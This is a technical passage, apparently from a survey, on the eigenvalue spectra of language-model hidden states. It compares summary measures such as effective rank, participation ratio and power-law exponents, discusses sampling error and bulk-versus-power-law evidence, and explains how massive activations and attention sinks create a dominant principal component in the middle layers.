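Trace normalisation multiplies every eigenvalue by the same number, so it changes neither their shares of the total nor the slope of a log-log plot. A noise edge must be rescaled by the same factor. Dividing each hidden state by its own length can change both the shares and the slope, because the factor varies between vectors. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* notes that this step can change the effective rank and the layer at which it is lowest.

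### Five summaries of a spectrum

Let pⱼ = λⱼ / Σλ be the share of the total variance along the j-th principal component. Researchers commonly use these summaries:

- The PC1 share is p₁, the share of the largest eigenvalue.
- The effective rank is exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ), the exponential of the entropy of the shares. It is 1 if a single direction has all the variance and d if all directions have the same.
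- The participation ratio is (Σλ)² / Σλ², which equals 1/Σpⱼ². It has the same extremes as the effective rank but gives large eigenvalues more weight.
- The decay exponent α is the downward slope of ln λⱼ against ln j, so that λⱼ is roughly proportional to j to the power −α.
- The variance share above the noise edge is the sum of the eigenvalues beyond the edge divided by the sum of all of them.

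In a spectrum with one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 eigenvalues of 1, the eigenvalues add up to 199 and the PC1 share is 100/199, or 50 per cent. The large eigenvalue contributes 0.35 to the entropy and the small ones together contribute 2.63, so the effective rank is exp(2.98) ≈ 19.7. The participation ratio is 199² / (100² + 99) ≈ 3.9. If the noise variance is 1 and the sample is so large that the edge lies just above 1, there is one spike and the share above the edge is again 50 per cent.

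This spectrum has one spike and variance in 100 directions, so neither 19.7 nor 3.9 is a count of anything in it. Chun and colleagues cite a finding that about as many leading components as the participation ratio typically explain 70 to 80 per cent of the variance. Here the participation ratio is 3.9, but the first four components explain only 52 per cent, because much of the variance is in the flat bulk.

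The exponent is less reliable. A line fitted to ranks 2 to 100 has a slope of zero, and one fitted to all 100 ranks gives α ≈ 0.20, although the spectrum isn't a power law. A fitting program returns an exponent for any list of eigenvalues, so the exponent means little without evidence that the line fits.

### RankMe and α-ReQ

Both the effective rank and the exponent came to language models from research on images. Roy and Vetterli proposed the effective rank in 2007. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) used it to judge image models trained without labels when there were no labelled examples for testing. They warn that RankMe should only be used to compare runs of the same training method, since factors other than rank also affect performance.

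The original RankMe formula uses each singular value's share of the sum of the data table's singular values. For a centred table, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. Li and colleagues keep the name RankMe but use the shares of the eigenvalues, as does the definition above. In the worked example, the singular values are proportional to one 10 and 99 ones, so the original formula gives about 88 instead of 19.7. Two papers can therefore report very different RankMe values for the same data.

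Recordings from the visual cortex of mice had shown variances that fell roughly as 1/j. Ghosh and colleagues fitted the exponent α to the features of image classifiers to see whether networks with α near 1 also did well on new tasks. Members of the same group later named the measure α-ReQ. Garrido and colleagues object that the measure relies on strong assumptions, which fail when the vectors collapse into a few dimensions.

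Li and colleagues point out one advantage of the exponent over the effective rank, which is that it does not depend on the model's width. For example, a power law with α = 1.3 has an effective rank of 19.6 in 100 dimensions and 43 in 1,000. Comparing the effective ranks of models with different widths can therefore confuse a difference in the number of eigenvalues with a difference in the shape of the spectrum.

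### How many texts are enough

Because sampling noise spreads the eigenvalues apart, too few texts make the variance look more concentrated than it is. For isotropic noise in 4,096 dimensions, where both measures should equal 4,096, random matrix theory predicts:

| Texts | Measured effective rank | Measured participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,567 | 1,344 |
| 15,000 | 3,573 | 3,217 |
| 150,000 | 4,040 | 3,987 |

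The error in the participation ratio has a simple source. For states with mean zero, the ratio equals the average of |xᵢ|²|xⱼ|² over all pairs of texts, divided by the average of (xᵢ·xⱼ)². The pairs include each text with itself, for which the dot product is the full squared length, far larger than it usually is for two different texts. These pairs inflate the denominator. When the states have similar lengths,

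1/measured ≈ 1/M + 1/true.

Chun and colleagues derive a version with an additional term, 1/d, for experiments that record only a sample of a much larger population of neurons. The spectrum of the model's hidden states doesn't need that term, because the researcher can record all d coordinates.

By this formula, a true participation ratio of 1,000 would come out as 326 with 483 texts and 938 with 15,000. A true ratio of 50 would come out as 45 and 49.8 with the same numbers of texts. The number of texts needed therefore depends on the dimensionality being measured as well as on d.

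Chun and colleagues correct the error by averaging only over combinations of different texts. They tested the correction on the last-token states of Llama 3, with 4,096 coordinates and at most 483 sentences per language. Their estimate hardly changed as they varied the number of sentences, while the ordinary estimate was far too low in small samples. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate still rose towards the middle layers and then fell, but it didn't show finer differences between layers. A biased estimate may be good enough to show a broad trend when the number of texts stays fixed, but not to compare studies with different numbers of texts.

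Li and colleagues say their measures need about 10,000 samples, and the trends they found over training held when they varied the sample size. Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 images for vectors of 2,048 dimensions, or 12.5 samples per dimension, compared with 3.7 for 15,000 texts and 4,096 dimensions.

Sampling also affects the exponent. For isotropic noise with 15,000 texts and 4,096 dimensions, the true slope is zero, but the measured slope would be about 0.09 between ranks 100 and 200, 0.14 between 200 and 400, and 0.25 between 400 and 800. This error would be negligible with 33.6 million independent rows, but the rows Liu and colleagues used are neighbouring tokens, so they are not independent. Liu and colleagues also trained one configuration three times with different random seeds and got nearly identical spectra.

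### Why one number cannot identify the shape

Very different spectra can have the same summary statistic. The table compares the worked example with two power laws, each with 100 eigenvalues that add up to 199. The last two columns again use a noise edge just above 1.

| Spectrum | PC1 share | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Eigenvalues above the edge | Variance share above the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
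| One of 100, 99 of 1 | 50% | 19.7 | 3.9 | 1 | 50% |
| Power law, α = 1.3 | 32% | 19.6 | 7.3 | 24 | 86% |
| Power law, α = 1.7 | 50% | 8.0 | 3.5 | 14 | 92% |

An effective rank of about 20 fits both the single spike and the power law with α = 1.3. A PC1 share of 50 per cent fits both the single spike and the power law with α = 1.7, and a power law with α near 1.62 would match the single spike's participation ratio. The number of eigenvalues above the edge separates these three cases, but a count of 24 could also come from 24 real spikes above a flat bulk. Reporting several summaries narrows the possibilities, but only the full list of eigenvalues can show whether there is a gap.

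For others to compare a spectrum with their own, a paper needs to state:

- the model and training checkpoint, the layer, and whether the states come from before or after the final normalisation;
- the source, languages and number of the texts, their length limit, and whether any are duplicates or share a template;
- which tokens it includes, and in particular whether it keeps the first one;
- whether it subtracts the mean, standardises the coordinates or rescales individual vectors;
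- the values of d and M, and how much the results vary between random subsets of the texts;
- whether the effective rank uses eigenvalues or singular values, which ranks the exponent covers and how well the line fits, and which noise variance sets the edge;
- all the eigenvalues, as a data file or at least a log-log plot, so that readers can compute any summary they need.

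## Do final-layer, last-token states really show a bulk with a few spikes?

The published evidence does not settle whether final-layer, last-token states show a bulk with a few spikes. Some researchers describe a bulk with spikes and others describe a power law, but they have examined different models, layers and kinds of vector. None of the works discussed below fits both descriptions to the full eigenvalue spectrum of these states in a next-token model.

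### Evidence for a bulk with spikes

Martin and Mahoney, who introduced the vocabulary for weight matrices, sorted their spectra into six shapes, ordered roughly by how far training has moved the matrix away from random numbers:

- Random-like: the Marchenko–Pastur law describes all the eigenvalues.
- Bleeding-out: a few eigenvalues lie just beyond the edge of the bulk.
- Bulk+Spikes: a few eigenvalues lie well beyond the edge.
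- Bulk-decay: the bulk loses its sharp edge and starts to trail off.
- Heavy-Tailed: the eigenvalues trail off as a power law, and no particular size separates signal from noise.
- Rank-collapse: one or a few eigenvalues dominate, and nearly all the others are close to zero.

Batch size alone can change the shape of a weight spectrum. When Martin and Mahoney lowered it from 500 examples per update to 2, the spectra of a small image classifier's fully connected layers changed gradually from Random-like to Heavy-Tailed. They expected all large, well-trained networks to have heavy-tailed weights, so they did not consider Bulk+Spikes the normal shape for large models. *SETOL* (2025), a later theory of weight spectra, still uses the term Bulk+Spikes and allows the usual Tracy–Widom margin above the bulk's edge.

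*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* describes the eigenvalues of activations in the same way, as a Marchenko–Pastur bulk with outliers. Its histograms show successive layers of BERT during training on SST, a collection of sentences labelled by sentiment. BERT reads a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next token, so it has no last-token state in the sense used here. Training on sentiment labels may also create a strong direction that separates positive from negative sentences.

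The match with the noise law is weaker evidence than it looks, because the compression method sets the noise variance from the same eigenvalues, so the edge moves with the spectrum. The method keeps the directions beyond the edge and retrains the smaller model to imitate the larger one. In BERT-base, this removed 81 per cent of the parameters, while average accuracy on three tasks rose by 1.8 per cent. The leading directions were therefore enough for those tasks after retraining. This is not evidence of a gap between the bulk and the spikes, because keeping the leading directions of a power-law spectrum could work just as well.

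*EigenTrack* uses two standard measures of the difference between distributions to compare activation spectra with the Marchenko–Pastur law for noise. A large difference could come from either spikes or a power law, since both depart from that law. A 30-token window also gives at most 30 non-zero eigenvalues, too few to show a bulk of thousands. Kim and colleagues do find spikes using the same noise theory, but in the token-space matrix of a single text.

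### Evidence for a power law

Li and colleagues report power laws for final-layer, last-token states in Pythia and OLMo-2 models. However, their main figures track the fitted exponent and the effective rank over training instead of showing the full spectra. They repeated the measurements on several subsets of the data and reported standard errors, but these measure how reproducible the exponent is, not whether a power law fits the spectra.

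Liu and colleagues plot the eigenvalues themselves on logarithmic axes, though for every token rather than only the last. Their fitted slopes early in training range from about 0.62 to 1.02. Each fit covers only a doubling of the rank, such as ranks 100 to 200, and many curves look straight over such a short range. An exponential decline is not a power law, but a straight line fitted to it on these axes over those ranks would have an R² of 0.992, meaning that it accounts for 99.2% of the variation.

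Their results also suggest that the spectra bend. They fitted separate slopes to ranks 10–40, 40–90 and 90–200 and compared each slope with the amount of training a run needed. The three slopes predicted that amount differently. If every spectrum were an exact power law, the three slopes would be equal and their predictions would match. Liu and colleagues' split between learned directions and a poorly learned tail would give two regimes joined by a bend, which is neither a single power law nor a flat bulk below a gap.

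The shape of the hidden-state spectrum also varies with training, as it did for weights. Liu and colleagues found that models trained with different batch sizes had different spectra even when their loss was the same, so a histogram from one model is weak evidence about language models in general.

Image networks provide a wider test of fit. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) tracked the covariance spectrum of small photographs through three kinds of network, before and after training. In every layer, a power law fitted the eigenvalues ranked 11 to 200 with an R² of at least 0.97. An exponential decline would reach only about 0.89 over that range, so the test rules it out.

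But the fit leaves out the ten largest eigenvalues, where a few spikes would be, and the main fits of Liu and colleagues start at rank 100 or later. None of these slopes would change if the top ten eigenvalues were a hundred times larger than the fitted line predicts. The fits are evidence against a flat bulk in the ranks they cover, but they can't rule out separate spikes among the larger eigenvalues they omit.

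Paquette and colleagues also prove a result that makes power laws in hidden layers less surprising. Suppose that the inputs are Gaussian and their j-th eigenvalue falls as j to the power −α, with α greater than 1. A layer with random weights then multiplies the inputs and applies a polynomial of degree p to each coordinate. For nearly all ranks, the j-th eigenvalue of the output is of the order of

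((log(j + 1))ᵖ⁻¹ / j)ᵅ.

For p = 1 this is the original power law, and for larger p the logarithm changes it only slowly. An untrained layer can therefore pass on a power law. But the logarithm does affect fitted slopes. With a true exponent of 1.31, three polynomials of degree two or three gave fitted exponents between 1.06 and 1.17. The theorem covers one random layer without attention, so it makes a power law in a transformer plausible but does not predict one.

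*More Than Efficiency* (Zuo and Khashabi, 2026) reports a "power-law-like decay" in the spectra of retrieval models, which represent each search query or document as a single vector so that a computer can match them. The example it plots is Sentence-T5 on two sets of queries, one of 1,406 and one of 1,000. Using one vector per text is close to the last-token design, but developers train these models to place related texts near each other, not to predict the next token. The description is also based on how the plots look, and with so few queries, sampling noise makes the decay steeper.

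### A first eigenvalue with 11 per cent of the variance

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports the share of variance along the first principal component in several models. In Pythia-1.4B (d = 2,048), the share was 11 per cent at the final block, far lower than in the middle layers. The default data are WikiText tokens at all positions rather than last-token states, so the figure is only a guide to the last-token spectrum.

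If all 2,048 directions had equal variance, each would have 0.049 per cent of it. The first component has about 225 times that share, which sounds like an obvious spike. A pure power law gives almost the same number, however. With α = 1, the first eigenvalue's share is

1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/2,048) = 1/8.20 ≈ 12.2 per cent.

So a spectrum that declines smoothly, with no gap, could have a larger first eigenvalue than the one Delisle and Tan measured. An exponent of about 0.97 would give 11 per cent.

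The two descriptions imply different second eigenvalues. The table compares a single spike above isotropic noise with a power law, where the first eigenvalue makes up 11 per cent of the total in both. The noise column is calculated for 50,000 independent vectors, the default number of activations Delisle and Tan used to estimate the first component.

| | One spike above isotropic noise | Power law, α ≈ 0.97 |
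|---|---|---|
| Share of the first eigenvalue | 11% | 11% |
| Share of the second | 0.06% | 5.6% |
| Share of the third | 0.06% | 3.8% |
| Second eigenvalue divided by the smallest | 2.3 | more than 800 |
| Effective rank | about 1,200 | about 330 |

The second eigenvalue's share differs by a factor of about 90 between these two cases, so listing just two eigenvalues would be enough to tell them apart.

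The comparison doesn't prove that Pythia-1.4B has a power-law spectrum, because the first eigenvalue's expected share depends strongly on the exponent. Over 2,048 dimensions, that share is about 2 per cent for α = 0.62, 5 per cent for α = 0.8 and 13 per cent for α = 1.02. If the rest of Pythia's eigenvalues followed a power law with α = 0.8, a first share of 11 per cent would be about twice the expected value, and the first eigenvalue might count as a spike. To find out, one would have to fit a power law to the other eigenvalues and extend it to rank 1.

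### How the axes change the picture

The same spectrum can look like a power law or like a bulk with spikes, depending on the axes. A power law with α = 1 over 2,048 dimensions, scaled to an average eigenvalue of 1, begins at 250, 125, 83, 62 and 50 and ends at 0.12. Most readers would see a bulk with spikes in an ordinary histogram of these eigenvalues with bars 5 units wide. The first bar contains 1,999 of the 2,048 eigenvalues, and four isolated bars, each one eigenvalue high, stand to the right of 50.

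A plot of log eigenvalue against log rank shows the same numbers as a straight line with no visible boundary. It is better for recognising a power law, but it can hide a modest gap. Its vertical axis has to run from 0.12 to 250, so a drop by a factor of 2 takes up only 9 per cent of the height. Yet such a drop is nearly as large as the whole spread of the noise bulk in the table above, where the largest and smallest eigenvalues differ by a factor of 2.3.

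The horizontal axis also distorts the picture. The first ten ranks fill 30 per cent of the width, while the lower half of the spectrum, more than a thousand eigenvalues, fills only the last 9 per cent. A flat bulk can therefore look like a short stretch at the end of a long decline. Printing both plots helps, as does enlarging the part of the histogram near zero.

### What would show that a spike is separate

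A separate spike requires a gap, but the gap expected in a smooth spectrum depends on rank. In a power law with α = 1, the first eigenvalue is twice the second, the second is 1.5 times the third, and the tenth is only 1.1 times the eleventh. A twofold drop would therefore be strong evidence of a break after the tenth eigenvalue, but not after the first, where a smooth decline would produce the same drop.

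The number of spikes should also settle down as the number of texts grows. If there are five strong spikes above isotropic noise, five eigenvalues lie beyond the Marchenko–Pastur edge with 15,000 texts, and still five with 150,000. A power law behaves differently, because more texts lower the edge and it passes further eigenvalues on the way. For α = 1, d = 4,096 and an average eigenvalue of 1, the number of population eigenvalues beyond the edge is:

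| Texts | Marchenko–Pastur edge | Eigenvalues beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 2.32 | 198 |
| 150,000 | 1.36 | 339 |
| 1,500,000 | 1.11 | 415 |

The count approaches 460, the number of eigenvalues above the average, only as the sample becomes very large. In a spiked model the count can also rise as weak directions cross the BBP threshold, but it levels off once the sample is large enough to reveal the weakest one. The added texts have to come from the same source, because a new language, for example, could add a real spike.

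If the remaining eigenvalues are noise, they should also fit a noise law. The Marchenko–Pastur law makes one prediction that doesn't require an estimate of σ². When there are more texts than dimensions, the largest bulk eigenvalue divided by the smallest should be close to

((1 + √c) / (1 − √c))².

If the true eigenvalues were all equal, sampling noise with 4,096 dimensions and 15,000 texts would make the largest measured eigenvalue about 10 times the smallest. Under the power law with α = 1, removing the five largest eigenvalues still leaves a ratio of nearly 700, even before sampling noise widens the range. A researcher could make this check from the list of eigenvalues alone, provided the texts are independent.

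A spectrum could pass the test for a gap but fail the test for noise. It would have a few separate spikes above a power law, and the smaller eigenvalues would also contain structure. The fits described above are compatible with this shape because they omit the largest eigenvalues. If a spectrum does have this shape, its largest eigenvalues can be called spikes, but the rest should not be treated as noise.

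### Noise that does not follow the Marchenko–Pastur law

A bulk can deviate from the Marchenko–Pastur law without being full of signals. *How Does Attention Help?* analyses a simplified model in which each text is a sequence of tokens from a fixed table of V random embeddings. The embeddings consist of noise plus one hidden direction that separates two classes of token. Attention turns each text into a single vector by taking a weighted average of its embeddings, with the same weights for every text.

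The noise spreads the eigenvalues twice in this model. The vocabulary is finite, so the V random embeddings have accidental correlations that remain however many texts we collect. These correlations give even the population covariance a spread-out bulk, which follows a Marchenko–Pastur law with ratio d/V. Sampling only M texts then spreads those eigenvalues again, with ratio d/M. The resulting bulk is wider and has a different shape, given by the free multiplicative convolution of the two laws.

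The attention weights affect the scale of this bulk but not its shape, which depends only on d/V and d/M. The scale is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 1/T if attention spreads equally over T tokens and 1 if it all goes to one token.

To see how much this could matter, take 4,096 dimensions, 15,000 texts and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and again set the average eigenvalue to 1. With a = d/V ≈ 0.082 and c = d/M ≈ 0.273, the upper edge of the bulk is the smallest value, over all positive m, of

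(1 + m)(1 + am)(1 + cm) / m.

The minimum, at m ≈ 1.5, is about 2.64, compared with an edge of 2.32 for the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur law. More than 100 noise eigenvalues would lie between the two edges, and someone using the ordinary edge would count them all as spikes.

In the ordinary spiked model, any real direction becomes visible with enough texts. With a finite vocabulary, the hidden direction stays invisible unless its strength relative to the noise, after averaging over tokens, exceeds a + √a, or about 0.37 in the example. Below that threshold, more texts would not help, because the obstacle is the random structure of the embedding table.

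*How Does Attention Help?* proves these results for very large matrices and confirms them in simulations, but doesn't test them on the hidden states of a trained transformer. Real attention weights vary from text to text, real embeddings are not random, and later layers transform the average in ways the paper's model leaves out. The edge of 2.64 should therefore not replace 2.32 as a test for real models. But the example shows that one attention-like average is enough to break the ordinary noise law, so we can't tell a noisy bulk from a power law just because that law fits poorly.

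## Why does a single direction dominate the middle layers, and what happens to it at the end?

In the middle layers of many language models, one direction accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variance of the hidden states across all tokens. This dominance comes from massive activations at a few tokens, usually including the first. Most of it disappears before the model makes its prediction, so a huge first eigenvalue in the middle layers is poor evidence for a spike in the final layer.

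### From a huge value to an attention sink

Each layer has several attention heads. A head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for that position and every earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, converts the results into weights with softmax, and uses those weights to sum the value vectors. The weights must sum to 1, so the head has to distribute the full weight even when no earlier token is relevant. Much of it often goes to the first token, whatever that token is, which makes the first token an attention sink. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that the sink's value vector is close to zero, so weight placed there adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

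Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations lead to sinks in Llama and Qwen models. The process starts in one or two early layers, usually in the feed-forward component. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, it is the feed-forward component of layer 7. Feed-forward components in these models multiply two functions of their input together, so the output can grow with the square of the input. In Llama 2 7B, the output in each of the few coordinates that become massive is approximately

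λ(s · h)²,

where h is the normalised input, s is a unit vector and λ is a number of very large size. With d = 4,096, h has length 64. If h points in a random direction, (s · h)² is about 1, but if h points along s, it is 4,096. The affected coordinates all have nearly the same s, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

The first token ends up near s because attention treats it the same way in every text. It can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and the attention component acts on it as a fixed linear map. Sun and colleagues put the vocabulary items of seven models in first position, and in each model at least 98 per cent of them developed massive activations. Full stops and newlines can develop them too. In some early heads these tokens attend mostly to themselves, so attention treats them nearly the same way as a first token.

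The next attention component receives the state after RMSNorm. Suppose one of the state's 4,096 coordinates is 1,000, another is 500 and the rest are around 1 in size. RMSNorm reduces the state's length from about 1,120 to 64, so the two large coordinates become 57 and 29, and the others shrink to about 0.06. Two tokens that share only the two large values would then have almost the same normalised state, with a cosine of about 0.997. Their keys are therefore nearly identical in every text. In some heads, most queries have a larger dot product with this fixed key than with ordinary keys, and those heads use the token as a sink.

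### Why one long vector takes over the spectrum

Suppose a text has 512 tokens, and the first token's hidden state has length 100 while the other 511 have length 1. The squared lengths add up to 10,000 + 511 = 10,511, and the first token accounts for 95.1 per cent of the total. The eigenvalues of the second-moment matrix divide up this same total, and the largest is at least as large as the share along any direction. The share along the first token's direction includes all 10,000 of that token's squared length, so the largest eigenvalue is at least 95.1 per cent of the total, wherever the other 511 vectors point.

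Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove the general version. Let M be the squared length of the first token's state, R the sum of the other squared lengths, and α the average squared cosine between the other states and the first, weighted by squared length. (This α is unrelated to the power-law exponent.) If X is the table of the text's hidden states, the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX is at least

M + αR.

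They also derive an upper limit on the entropy of the eigenvalue shares. In the example, with α = 0, this limit means the effective rank is below 1.65, whereas 512 perpendicular states of equal length would have an effective rank of 512.

The theorem concerns states without the mean subtracted, but centring makes little difference here. If a fraction f of the vectors have the value a along some direction and the rest have 0, the variance along it is

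f(1 − f)a².

With f = 1/512 and a = 100, this is 19.5. The other directions together have a variance of about 1, so the share is again 95 per cent. Centring would remove the large value only if every vector had it.

In Pythia 410M, the bound nearly equals the measured value in the middle layers, where the massive activations are present. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested six models on 7,500 school maths problems. The spectrum collapsed at the same layers where the first token's state became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer and the sinks appeared. Because these changes could have a common cause, they deleted what the first feed-forward component adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The first token's state then stayed within twice the length of the others, the sinks disappeared, and their entropy measure stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Some models, including Pythia 410M,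 build up the massive activations in several stages, and the collapse disappears completely only if one deletes the contributions from every stage.

### How the values disappear

Sun and colleagues found that a few components near the end of the network cancel the massive activations by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, the feed-forward components of the last two layers do this. In Llama 3 8B, the last component does it, so the hidden states one layer earlier still contain the massive activations.

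Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found instead that the first token's state levels off or shrinks somewhat, while the other tokens' states grow much longer, starting about halfway through the network. The ratio of the first token's length to the others' falls from over 1,000 to under 10. This may be compatible with Sun and colleagues' account, because they tracked the three largest coordinates rather than the length of the whole vector.

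The effect on the eigenvalue shares is the same whether the first state mainly shortens or the other states mainly lengthen. In the 512-token example, shortening the first state from 100 to 10 reduces its share of the squared length to 100/611, or 16 per cent. Lengthening the other states from 1 to 10 gives the same share, 10,000/61,100.

The final normalisation then gives all states similar lengths. Delisle and Tan measured the PC1 share throughout the 12-layer Pythia-160M. It was 5 per cent for the embeddings, 59 per cent after the third layer and about 93 per cent after the fourth. It was still 64 per cent after the last layer, but only 6 per cent after the final normalisation. In the larger Pythia-1.4B, most of the fall came before the final normalisation. The share was 93 to 94 per cent at layers 3 and 12, but had dropped to 11 per cent at the last layer.

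In randomly initialised copies of Pythia-160M, the first eigenvalue accounted for about 4 per cent of the variance after the final normalisation, so one nearly as large as the trained model's can arise without training. The trained model's second eigenvalue accounted for 2.2 per cent. A single spike above isotropic noise would give a second share of about 0.15 per cent, and a power law with the same first share would give about 3.5 per cent. The first two eigenvalues therefore fit neither pattern, at least for states at all positions.

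### How much depends on a few tokens

In the ten models Delisle and Tan studied, the PC1 share at the middle layer ranged from about 70 per cent in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. They also recomputed the share without the first position and without special tokens, such as the start marker that some models place before every text.

| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | Without first position and special tokens |
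|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start marker | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and in Llama with its start marker, nearly all of the dominance comes from the first position. In Pythia and Qwen, other tokens also have massive activations, so dropping the first position changes little. The two Llama rows show that the first position's effect can depend on the input format as well as the model.

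Even when the dominance survives this exclusion, it can come from very few tokens. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed every hidden state whose norm was more than five times the median. This excluded 0.8 per cent of the tokens and lowered the PC1 share from 99.7 to 2.9 per cent at layer 7, and from 99.1 to 2.5 per cent at layer 18.

Text length matters for the same reason. If each text contains about the same number of states with very large norms, whatever its length, those states make up a smaller fraction of the tokens in longer texts. At a middle layer of Pythia-160M, the PC1 share was 88 per cent with 128-token texts, so the variance along PC1 was about 7 times the variance in all other directions combined. That ratio should fall to a quarter with 512 tokens and about a sixteenth with 2,049, giving PC1 shares of 64 and 31 per cent. The measured shares were 67 and 33 per cent. The figures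 in the table come from passages of at most 128 tokens, so they would probably be lower for long documents.

### What the direction encodes

For Pythia-1.4B at layer 12, Delisle and Tan compared each state's coordinate along PC1 with the state's length. The correlation was above 0.999, both at the first position and elsewhere, so the PC1 coordinate almost entirely reflects length.

The relation to token frequency is less clear. The rank correlation between frequency and the size of the PC1 coordinate was about 0.54 over all tokens, but −0.62 among first tokens. Yet a linear regression on PC1 explained at most 1.4 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of token frequency in any of eight models. Both results can hold because a rank correlation picks up small but consistent differences among ordinary tokens, while a few enormous values dominate a linear regression.

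PC1 was also a poor predictor of how strongly a token would attend to the first position in the next layer. It explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in seven of the eight models and 13 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. The rest of the hidden state, with PC1 removed, explained 74 to 94 per cent in every model except Qwen-2.5-7B, where it explained 21 per cent. PC1 marks the sink token, but most of the information about which tokens will attend to it lies in other directions.

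PC1 seems to hold little information about what a text says. Delisle and Tan trained linear classifiers to recognise topic, sentiment and emotion from the average hidden state of each text. Average accuracy was between 79 and 86 per cent in eight models, and removing PC1 changed it by less than 0.2 percentage points. With PC1 alone, accuracy was only 38 to 40 per cent.

### Does a model need massive activations?

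A direction can matter for the computation even if it carries little information about the text. Delisle and Tan replaced every state's coordinate along PC1 at the middle layer with the average coordinate. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the prediction loss from 2.60 to 4.61, which increased perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from about 13 to 100. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. Doing the same along random directions had almost no effect.

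They then used a separate average for each position, so that the first token kept its large value but lost anything specific to the text. Llama's loss returned to 2.60, and GPT-2's also recovered almost completely. These two models need the large value, but it doesn't have to vary with the text. Qwen's loss only fell to 4.44, as expected if its massive activations also occur at positions that vary from text to text.

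This shows that trained models depend on massive activations, but a model trained without them might do just as well. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one part of the design at a time. Their sink ratio measures how common sinks are among the attention heads.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
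|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each component's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gated attention | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

All five models have similar perplexity (lower is better). With extra normalisation, the largest activation fell by 86 per cent while the sinks hardly changed, so sinks don't require such extreme values. In the last row, the sinks became much rarer while the activations grew tenfold. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks and extreme activations usually occur together because of the standard design, and that neither is necessary for good language modelling.

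Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give massive activations a more useful role. In their view, the sinks stop tokens from mixing too much information in the middle layers, and the compression of the spectrum helps explain why these layers work so well for classification. Delisle and Tan's results are evidence against the claim about classification, because their classifiers worked equally well without PC1. But they removed this direction only after the model had computed its states, so their test can't show whether a model without massive activations would have learned equally good states.

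The evidence suggests that massive activations result from the architecture and that trained models come to rely on them. The main reservation is that Sun and colleagues tested only one model size, used 100 billion training tokens in most runs, and judged performance by perplexity. They also didn't compare hidden-state spectra, so how far the PC1 share falls in each design has yet to be measured.

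### Sinks as spikes in the token-space covariance

Kim and colleagues study what sinks do to the output of attention. If A is the table of attention weights in one head and V contains the value vectors, the output is Y = AV. Suppose that the value vectors of different tokens are uncorrelated and of similar length. The token-space covariance is then, on average, proportional to

AAᵀ = a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ + … ,

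where the column aⱼ lists the weight that each position gives to token j. If 512 positions each give half of their weight to the first token, the squared length of a₁ is 512 × 0.25 = 128. A token that receives a weight of 1/512 from every position contributes only 0.002. A strong sink therefore produces a large eigenvalue.

Centring matters much more here than it did for massive activations. If every position gives the sink the same weight, the sink adds the same vector to every output, and subtracting the mean over positions removes it, so only differences in the weight can produce a spike. In an ungated 1-billion-parameter Qwen model, the sinks' directions contained 64 per cent of the leading eigenvector's squared length in the raw data, but 6 per cent after centring and standardising. Kim and colleagues caution against comparing these two figures directly, though centring should cause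 a drop. Both are well above the roughly 0.3 per cent expected for random directions.

The gate they examine, also shown in the table above, multiplies each coordinate of the attention output by a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current hidden state. In a spiked model, this can push a sink below the BBP threshold. For example, if the noise variance is 1 and c, here the ratio of tokens to dimensions, is 0.25, the threshold is 0.5. A sink of strength 2 produces a separate eigenvalue, but if the gate keeps only a fifth of that strength, the remaining 0.4 is too weak to produce one. This example assumes that the noise variance stays the same. A learned gate also changes the noise, so Kim and colleagues treat the threshold only as an idealised guide.

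They trained two versions of Pythia-410M on 15 billion tokens, one with the gate and one without, and compared their spectra on 512-token texts:

| | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| Largest eigenvalue divided by the noise edge | 18.4 | 12.5 |
| Variance share above the noise edge | 68% | 55% |
| Effective rank | 89 | 153 |
| Largest activation in the hidden states | 320 | 67 |

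The gated model also had slightly lower perplexity, which supports the view that strong sinks are unnecessary. But its largest eigenvalue was still 12.5 times the noise edge, so sinks can't explain most of the departure from noise. Softpick, a replacement for softmax whose weights need not sum to 1, provides similar evidence. In a 340-million-parameter model trained with it, attention to the strongest sinks fell by a factor of 24, but the largest eigenvalue fell only from 15.4 to 13.7 times the edge.

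### What this means for last-token spectra

A set of last-token states contains no first-token states, except from texts one token long. In GPT-2, or in Llama with its start marker, the middle-layer spectrum of last-token states should therefore lack the dominant first eigenvalue that appears when all tokens are included.

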